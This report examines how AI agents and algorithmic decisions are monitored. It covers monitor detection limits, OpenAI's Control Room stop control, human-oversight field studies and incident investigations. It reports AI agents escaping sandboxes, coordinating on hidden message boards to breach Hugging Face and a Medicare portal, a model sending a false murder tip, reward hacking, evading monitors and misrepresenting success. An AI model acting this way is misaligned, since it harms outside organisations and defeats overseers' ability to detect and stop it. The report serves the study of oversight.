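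The drawback is that a trick keeps the high reward it earned, so training may reinforce it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's answer is to remove training tasks that invite cheating and to penalise cheating with automated graders without access to the chain of thought. These graders can penalise only cheating that shows in the finished work, so they miss some of the cases that monitors read the reasoning to catch.

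Detection also depends on which model the monitor uses. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from instructions optimised for Sol, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's account contains no detection rates. Without those rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether detection rose, for example, from 50% to 60% or from 90% to 99%.

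### What developers' own records show

Researchers know which test sessions contain a failure, so they can count how many a monitor misses. But these failures are artificial, and a monitor that catches them may do worse on real ones. Records of ordinary use contain real failures, but they don't show how many the monitor missed.

*OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, published in March 2026, describes how OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking read the full record of each session, including the chain of thought and every tool call, and judged whether the agent's actions fitted the user's intentions and the company's rules. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of sessions. OpenAI did not know the monitor's *false-negative rate*, the share of real failures it misses, so the number of alerts doesn't measure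 how often the agents misbehave.

A separate study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors in about 2%, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Each rate is about 400 times the rate of moderate alerts in the 20-million example. The agents, the tasks and the definitions of a severe case all differed, so the gap doesn't show how many failures OpenAI's monitor missed. To make such rates comparable, developers would have to explain exactly what they count.

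Real use and tests can also differ in unexpected ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports on models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect them to behave best under observation. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help a developer choose between two models even if it gives the wrong failure rate for both.

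OpenAI has tried to combine the advantages of both kinds of evidence. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the responses of their tools, but mistakes in the simulation can reveal to the agent that the task isn't real. OpenAI also uses auditor agents to search for failures too rare to turn up in ordinary traffic, then checks whether its safeguards would detect them. To find problems that nobody has thought to test for, it searches past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsens and has AI judges assess whether the model's behaviour could have caused this. This method would miss problems that users enjoy, such as flattery.

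Anthropic monitors its models mostly after the fact. According to Diario TI, it reviews transcripts of internal use with weaker models than the ones being monitored. Such monitors may have trouble following what a more capable model is doing. Anthropic says its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but it publishes no percentages. It samples only 0.2% of some traffic, and that traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

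When transcripts are reviewed later, failures can go undiscovered for a long time. On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the company discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. A monitor that finds a failure that late can still help the developer fix the model, but it can't stop the police from receiving the report.

Google DeepMind's plan, published in June 2026, treats the company's agents as potential insider threats. It proposes to judge monitoring by its coverage, ability to detect, and response time. A prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents and provided the basis for a live monitor of the company's Gemini Spark agent. Calculating the prototype's coverage would also require the total number of tasks the agents carried out.

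DeepMind found that most of the events its prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or overeager agents, with no hostile intent. This helps developers decide how to fix the agents, since clearer instructions can prevent a misunderstanding. But agents can still do damage without hostile intent. The programmer in the first section lost her only copy of some data to an agent that was trying to tidy up.

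Outside reviewers found gaps in monitoring coverage at both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly judged that internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. If limited capabilities are keeping the risk low, monitoring has to improve at least as fast as the models do.

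### From an alert to a stop

After expanding its monitoring, OpenAI replayed the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident to test its current monitors. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point, and OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to step in.

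The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. A new kind of failure would also be a fairer test, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident and its engineers already knew what they needed to catch.

A 30-hour warning is also useful only if someone receives it. False alarms prevent OpenAI from running alerts around the clock for all its work. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can reach a responder at any hour. For most other traffic, alerts go out only during working hours, and for internal Codex traffic they are off. The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations, so if a similar alert were triggered at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it might not reach anyone until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

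Automatic pauses could close this gap, and OpenAI already uses them for some critical alerts. In August, it began expecting staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false. In October, it was still working on a safeguard that would do this automatically. Such a rule lets work stop before anyone is certain of a failure. But each false alarm that nobody dismisses in time interrupts legitimate work, so the amount of disruption depends on the false-alarm rate.

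OpenAI's September network escape showed why stopping a run needs its own mechanism. The monitor raised an alert and a person acknowledged it, but NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company admitting that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped.

In November, OpenAI introduced a central stop control called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

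1. A researcher starts a job, and the job gets a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or researcher has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses to produce any more output for it.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which arises because the engine stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the number of requests. Researchers often change their own code, so OpenAI put the control in the inference engine, where a stop doesn't depend on that code. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's other processes may keep running, but they get nothing more from the model. Control Room also *fails closed*,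 meaning that the engine refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down. This prevents a fault from leaving agents without a stop control, but one fault can also halt research across the company.

The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response time:

| Step | OpenAI's figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| From the failure to an alert | 15 minutes in the September escape, about 30 in the replay | One is a single case and the other a reconstruction |
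| From the alert to a person | Usually within 15 minutes for high-priority security alerts | Hours and types of work for which alerts are off |
| From the person to a decision | A target of 30 minutes for critical alerts | How often staff meet the target |
| From the decision to the end of model output | At most 35 seconds | Anything outside OpenAI's research systems |

The usual times add up to roughly an hour, nearly all of it before anyone uses Control Room. Making the 35-second last step instant would therefore barely shorten the total, while faster decisions could save many minutes. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the control, how many false alerts led to a stop, or any independent test of its speed.

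### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, although Help Net Security reports that this varies between types of work. At that rate, a company that spends $1 million a month running agents would spend another $200,000 monitoring them, not counting the pay of people who investigate alerts.

Monitoring may cost other companies more or less. Activation probes need access to a model's internals, which customers of a closed model usually don't have. If they want their own monitor, they therefore usually can't use probes as OpenAI's first layer does to reduce how much a language model has to read. They could save money by fully reviewing only sessions in which an agent can delete data or spend money, or by using a weaker model as the monitor, but either way some failures will get through.

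Monitoring also competes with other work for computing power, and during an incident it can halt research. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome. The pause was due as much to containing the failure as to detecting it. A company could monitor less closely to avoid such pauses, but it would then risk a more serious incident and a longer pause.

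### The privacy objection

Automated monitors read everything in a session, which can include unpublished code, medical details or an employee's private messages. Layer 3 also combines the session with network records. Even people who are careful about who sees their work may not realise that a monitor reads it. A system meant to catch misbehaving agents could also let an employer watch its staff.

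OpenAI's main reply is that it limits who sees the results. It also monitors some outside use of its most capable models, but NDTV Profit reports that this system does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. Where the software allows it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's search through past ChatGPT conversations covers only users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models.

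These limits address part of the objection, because fewer strangers read the conversation. But software still scans it, and the user has to trust the developer to keep to its rules. The limits also weaken oversight. A small business with no security team has nobody to receive the alerts, and a user keen to finish may tell the agent to continue.

Some customers have contracts under which OpenAI keeps none of their data. OpenAI applies these terms to its monitoring system too, which can limit the context available to the monitor. If an agent works for such a customer over several days, the monitor may be unable to compare Thursday's actions with Monday's and could miss harm that builds up over many steps.

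Activation probes might reduce this conflict, because they can score a session while the model runs, without anyone storing the text. But a score alone can't show whether the agent in the database example stole a password or had permission to use it. A person or another program would still have to read the session to find out.

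## Field studies and surveys of oversight at work

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether experienced staff follow a risk score when it is wrong. Companies can plant failures to test their monitors, but planting wrong scores in real reports of child abuse would be unethical. The study instead used a software fault that had accidentally produced wrong scores in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

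### Call screeners with a faulty score

Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case. One model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. Workers see the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the software labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

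The fault made some database queries return zeros instead of real values. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required workers to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had it. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers opened a child-welfare case for more than half of the underrated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline staff therefore seem to have spotted real risks that the displayed score did not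 reflect.

Workers overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, but they also overrode many correct ones. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, workers must have overridden about 32% of the correct ones to produce the overall figure of 66%. With each override treated as a flag, the product score from the first section would be 0.43 × 0.68 ≈ 0.29, barely above the 0.25 of a coin toss. This understates the workers' judgment, because even a correct high score isn't always a reason to investigate. A worker might know that a colleague visited the same family last month.

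Workers may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong. They had heard the call and could read the family's records, so they may have judged the case for themselves and given the score little weight. This protects families just as well, but it doesn't help anyone find the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed the values behind each score. They apparently corrected individual cases without realising that many of the errors shared a cause.

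They took some account of the score. They investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score called for a mandatory label, up from 58% before the tool arrived, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not determine how many needless investigations the fault caused. They would have needed to know how workers treated similar cases before the tool arrived, but they could not reconstruct which earlier cases the fault would have affected. They also knew what social workers decided only for the families who were investigated.

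De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers coped so well, though the study did not test them. The workers still had the original records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The tool also gave no explanations; if it had, workers might have been less inclined to look at the records themselves. If earlier experience mattered most, the protection could fade as the county hires people who have always worked with a score.

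### Judges who use their discretion

Judges in Virginia also departed from an algorithm's recommendations, but with less encouraging results. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied courts that began using predictions of reoffending to help with sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but the study found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

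One explanation for the lack of improvement is that judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests they had other aims. A judge who gives a high-risk defendant a short sentence because the crime was minor may have judged the risk correctly. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac attributed the result at least partly to judges' discretion. Judges may also have learned little new from the scores.

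The 2019 paper also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias. Judges may have learned where the scores were unreliable or gone back to their old habits.

The power to override can also introduce bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants widened after judges received risk scores. Judges followed the recommendations more often in whiter counties, and they overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, call workers' willingness to follow the score did not vary by race in a way that worsened existing disparities.

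Overseers may also correct mistakes in one direction more than in the other. In Maryland, where human errors made some sentencing recommendations wrong, judges tended to discount those that were too high, but were more likely to go along with those that were too low for violent offences. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low. This may be because people look hardest for the mistake they fear most, such as leaving a child in danger or imprisoning someone for too long. If so, an organisation can't assume that staff who catch one kind of error will catch its opposite.

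### Clerks who could hardly change a profile

The Polish job centres described in the first section show why a low override rate is hard to interpret. Their system gave each unemployed person a profile after a computer-based interview. According to GISWatch, each item of data scored from 0 to 8 points. HIIG reports that one question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers. The total score determined the profile, which determined what help a person could apply for. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

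HIIG also reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. Clerks working under such rules would change few profiles even if they disagreed with many, so a low override rate wouldn't show that the profiles were right. It wouldn't show automation bias either, since a clerk might see an error and still be unable to do much about it. However, formal obstacles don't always keep overrides rare. Allegheny workers closed about a third of the "mandatory" cases without an investigation, although they needed a supervisor's approval each time.

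Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the Polish system used unreliable data and misapplied its statistical model. Its designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. Clerks could not have fixed these problems by changing profiles one at a time.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, unemployed people could not correct the system either, because they had no way to challenge the computer's decision or demand that a person step in. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, used freedom of information law and a court case to obtain the questions and scoring rules, and published them. This helped people understand their results, but some also used the rules to game the interview. Openness can therefore help outsiders oversee a system while making its data less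 reliable.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

An overseer with enough power and information can still lose the skill needed to spot errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer.

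*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 60 per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 16 to 105).

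The doctors may have become less skilled or less attentive without the AI. But the study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI may also have differed from those examined before it arrived, for example if doctors preferred to use AI on certain patients. The season or a longer-term trend could also have contributed. The decline remained after statistical adjustment, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured.

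A newer trial in Norway did not find a decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
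|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier examinations) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. The inexperienced doctors' apparent lasting improvement, to 36.3% in the last phase, almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who had found polyps least often before AI did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in that phase, which raised the average. The group's patients in that phase were also older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make finding a polyp more likely, so they could have hidden a small loss of skill.

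The two studies differ on the size of any decline. In Norway, the odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted Polish figure was 0.69, below this range. However, the studies counted different things, so a doctor who began to miss only very small adenomas would look worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. The Norwegian doctors also knew they were in a trial, which may have kept them alert. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk for overseers, but its size is unclear.

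### Approving, interrupting or ignoring agents

The most detailed field data on the oversight of AI agents come from the records of Claude Code. Its experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic reports that users with around 10 sessions interrupt 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

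Fewer approvals does not necessarily mean less oversight, because someone who has switched off approvals can still watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. People who approve every command rarely need to interrupt, since they can refuse a bad one. But approving 200 harmless commands one by one could also leave a person too bored to notice when the next one deletes a folder.

A higher interruption rate doesn't prove that oversight has improved. About 32% of interruptions supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user has had enough help to continue alone. More importantly, nobody knows how many turns users should have interrupted.

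In a hypothetical example, an agent goes wrong in 10 of a new user's 100 turns, and the user stops 5 of them. An experienced user sets harder tasks, so the agent goes wrong in 20 of 100 turns, and the user stops 9. The interruption rate is higher for the experienced user, at 9% of turns instead of 5%, but the share of errors caught is lower, at 45% instead of 50%. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could partly explain the rise in interruptions.

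The records also can't show whether a person is watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A user could read every line of a 45-minute turn or be away the whole time, and the log would look the same unless they stepped in.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, where errors may be harder to spot. These figures are upper bounds because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Some of the actions may have been tests, and some agents may have had human reviewers whom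 Anthropic couldn't see.

More recent figures suggest that users approve many actions with little checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may be more willing to think about one plan than about dozens of commands, though a user can reject a plan out of preference, without having found an error.

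Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but the decline suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive.

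An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making this check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. In October, the company said it would extend this default to most Claude apps. Future records will therefore contain fewer human approvals even if users' habits stay the same.

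Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users mostly chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged automated-check sessions three times as often as manual-approval sessions, sessions with such actions would be slightly more common under the automated check (3 × 2.4% = 7.2%, against 6.3%). Anthropic, which supplied all of these figures, also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer.

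### Where the field is kinder than the laboratory, and where it is harsher

People in the laboratory often followed wrong advice, whereas call workers and judges frequently departed from it. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where people could in principle find the right answer. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern predictions of human behavior, where even the best forecaster will often be wrong. A radiologist may assume that the software has detected something, while a judge may doubt that any formula can predict what a defendant will do next year.

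Overseers also did better in the field when they had their own information, as the Allegheny workers did. But those workers' success may not be typical. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that technical faults are common and that organisations rarely disclose them. A county willing to let researchers study its mistakes may also be unusually careful in other ways.

In other respects, oversight was harder in the field than in the laboratory. Laboratory participants can usually change an answer with a click, but the Polish clerks had to overcome rules that made changes difficult. Field studies can also reveal effects that take months to appear, such as the judges' declining use of the scores and the possible loss of skill in colonoscopy. In Virginia, freely overriding the system did not guarantee better results.

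### What organisations report about their monitoring

Such studies cover a handful of workplaces. For a broader view, Rao and colleagues asked people who build, use and evaluate AI systems what makes monitoring difficult. In the NIST workshops, held in April and May 2025, they heard from 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants in a larger meeting. Two reviewers sorted the comments, along with passages from published papers, into six kinds of monitoring:

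| Kind of monitoring | Main question | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable answers to check its outputs against |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Little knowledge of who uses it and what they want |
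| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour that is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Harm spread so thinly that no single incident report reveals it |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published material, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. People's responses to the systems were also central to what happened in Allegheny County and Virginia.

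Many of the difficulties affect all six kinds of monitoring. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, and some didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Others described competitive pressure to move fast, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. Employees may also use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" If an organisation can't answer that question, its monitoring doesn't lead to intervention.

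Information also gets lost between organisations. Developers often don't know how people use their models unless the deployer monitors that use and tells them. Deployers may not know what a supplier does with their data. Participants pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents and often treat the relevant information as confidential. A lack of public reports about a system is therefore weak evidence that it works well.

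The NIST findings describe what experts consider difficult but do not measure how many organisations monitor their systems. A problem raised in many comments is not necessarily more common or more serious than one raised in few. For the smaller workshops, the organisers also invited people who knew about monitoring, so organisations that do none were probably underrepresented.

A 2023 survey of US hospitals, which Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs*, provides better figures on how common local testing is. According to MedTech Dive, 1,696 hospitals, or about 65% of those surveyed, used AI or other predictive models connected to their patient records. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of those hospitals had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them locally for bias. About 660 hospitals were therefore using predictive models without reporting a local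 test of accuracy.

Local tests matter because a model that works in one hospital may work less well in another with different patients or record-keeping. Hospitals were more likely to report local testing if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or had developed their own models. Patients at poorer hospitals may therefore be less protected even when their doctors use the same software.

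Newer figures from the US health department's technology office show wider use, with 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 (ASTP, 2025). Most of these hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias and checked them after introduction, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital could truthfully report that it evaluates predictive AI after testing only one of the twenty models its staff use.

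ASTP also found that three-quarters of hospitals held more than one group or department accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Specialists in medicine, data and safety may each contribute what they know, or each may assume somebody else is doing the checking. The survey can't show which is happening because it records what hospitals say they do. To find out what the checks achieve, a researcher would need to know which faults they found, how long those faults had lasted and whether anyone changed or withdrew a model as a result.

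## What incident investigations found

Incident investigations supply some of the details that hospital surveys leave out, such as what went wrong, how long it lasted and who knew. In the table below, time to detection is how long the responsible organisation took to recognise the event.

| System | Status | What happened | Time to detection | Time to intervention or disclosure | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
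| Robodebt, Australia | In public use | The government demanded money that many people did not owe | Government lawyers objected in 2014, before launch | The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019 | Officials did not act on warnings |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Under test | Agents broke into another company's systems | 8 days from the start of the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face after 9 days and the public after 10 | Monitors were off, and staff let the agents continue after an earlier alert |
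| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Internal | An agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics website | At most 54 days | OpenAI told the government after 83 days | Nobody noticed at the time, and disclosure was slow |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | Under test | Models gained unauthorised access to real systems | At least 3 weeks for a case in June | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | Tests had internet access by mistake, and monitors sampled little of the traffic |
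| Anthropic model, Philadelphia police | Under test | A model sent a false tip about a murder | 72 days | Anthropic told the police after 81 days | Instructions did not forbid sending forms |
| OpenAI model, September network escape | In training | A model reached the live internet | 15 minutes at most | A person began a review 3 minutes later, but the run continued for about 2.5 hours | The run did not stop automatically |

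Only Robodebt and the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users were in public use. The other cases come from companies' own training, testing and internal work, where agents often run with fewer safeguards than customers get. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. These incidents therefore can't show how often the agents that customers use misbehave, but they are better evidence of how companies respond to misbehavior.

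### Robodebt and the warnings that did not stop it

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Its central error was *income averaging*. Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the total evenly between the fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The year's total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The student truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits, but the calculation makes it look as though they hid A$1,000 each fortnight.

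Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches like this one, for example by asking an employer for pay records. The new scheme left recipients to explain the mismatch, sometimes years later. If they did not reply or could no longer find their payslips, the department could use the average. The government had removed the check most likely to catch the error, and people who had done nothing wrong could end up in debt because they had lost paperwork.

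In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging in this way did not fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case and the department kept using the method. A law firm reached a similar conclusion in 2018, but the department left the firm's advice in draft. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when a court challenge was under way.

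Several people had already identified the fault, so better detection would not have helped much. None of them could stop the scheme, because the lawyers could only give advice and the tribunal ruled on one case at a time. The officials who could have halted it had reasons to continue, including the targets for debt notices described in the first section. The tribunal cases resemble the Allegheny County hotline, where workers corrected individual scores but nobody fixed the underlying fault, although in Australia the department knew about the rulings.

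### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on the test. But people at OpenAI had seen related behaviour weeks earlier, according to the dates in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that the agents had turned a shared software library into a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

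The agents kept going until they overloaded the library, which failed late on 4 July. This time responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the library offline and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although staff had identified it eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board.

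About 1,200 agents used this board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which reached Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. That activity had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, but while investigating it OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which recognised some of them. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

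OpenAI therefore discovered its role partly because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. It might have found out anyway, since Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Containment took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because staff had found the cause of the alert and had the power to stop the run. They may have thought suspicious activity was normal in a hacking test. If so, they needed a rule for telling when the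 agents had gone beyond the test.

### Two incidents that companies found months later

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had denied the agent certain information. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

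Documents that the government later released to parliament show a long delay in reporting the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent gained access early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a search of billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

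The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff read it almost 36 hours later. They began to check the claim after the weekend. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", but his own government then took nine days from the email's arrival to tell his office and the national cybersecurity coordinator about the incident.

The Indian Express reports that the search that uncovered the breach is still costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day as it reviews 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents. Live monitoring would also have cost money, but it could have allowed OpenAI to warn those organisations while they still had time to limit the damage.

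A false police tip from an Anthropic model did little damage, mainly because of a spam filter. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. A Philadelphia police page asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The filter caught the message before any investigator saw it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

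Anthropic found the message on 28 September, ended the automated test that had produced it, and added a further check for future tests. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) gives the date as 8 October and adds that Anthropic completed its technical checks first. Anthropic also suspended internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

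In both cases, finding the incident took longer than reporting it. If Anthropic had called the police on the day it found the tip, they would have heard 72 days after the event instead of 81. Immediate reporting would have saved more time in OpenAI's case, since it knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 of the 83 days.

### The escape that monitors caught

OpenAI took eight days to detect the Hugging Face attack. Its monitors did much better two months later in the network escape of 20 September, which a person began reviewing within 18 minutes.

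The biggest difference between the July attack and the September escape is probably that the monitors were on in September. After the July attack, OpenAI began to require chain-of-thought monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also set up automated alerts to researchers and security engineers. But the September escape was a different kind of failure, so comparing the two incidents can't show how much of the improvement came from these changes.

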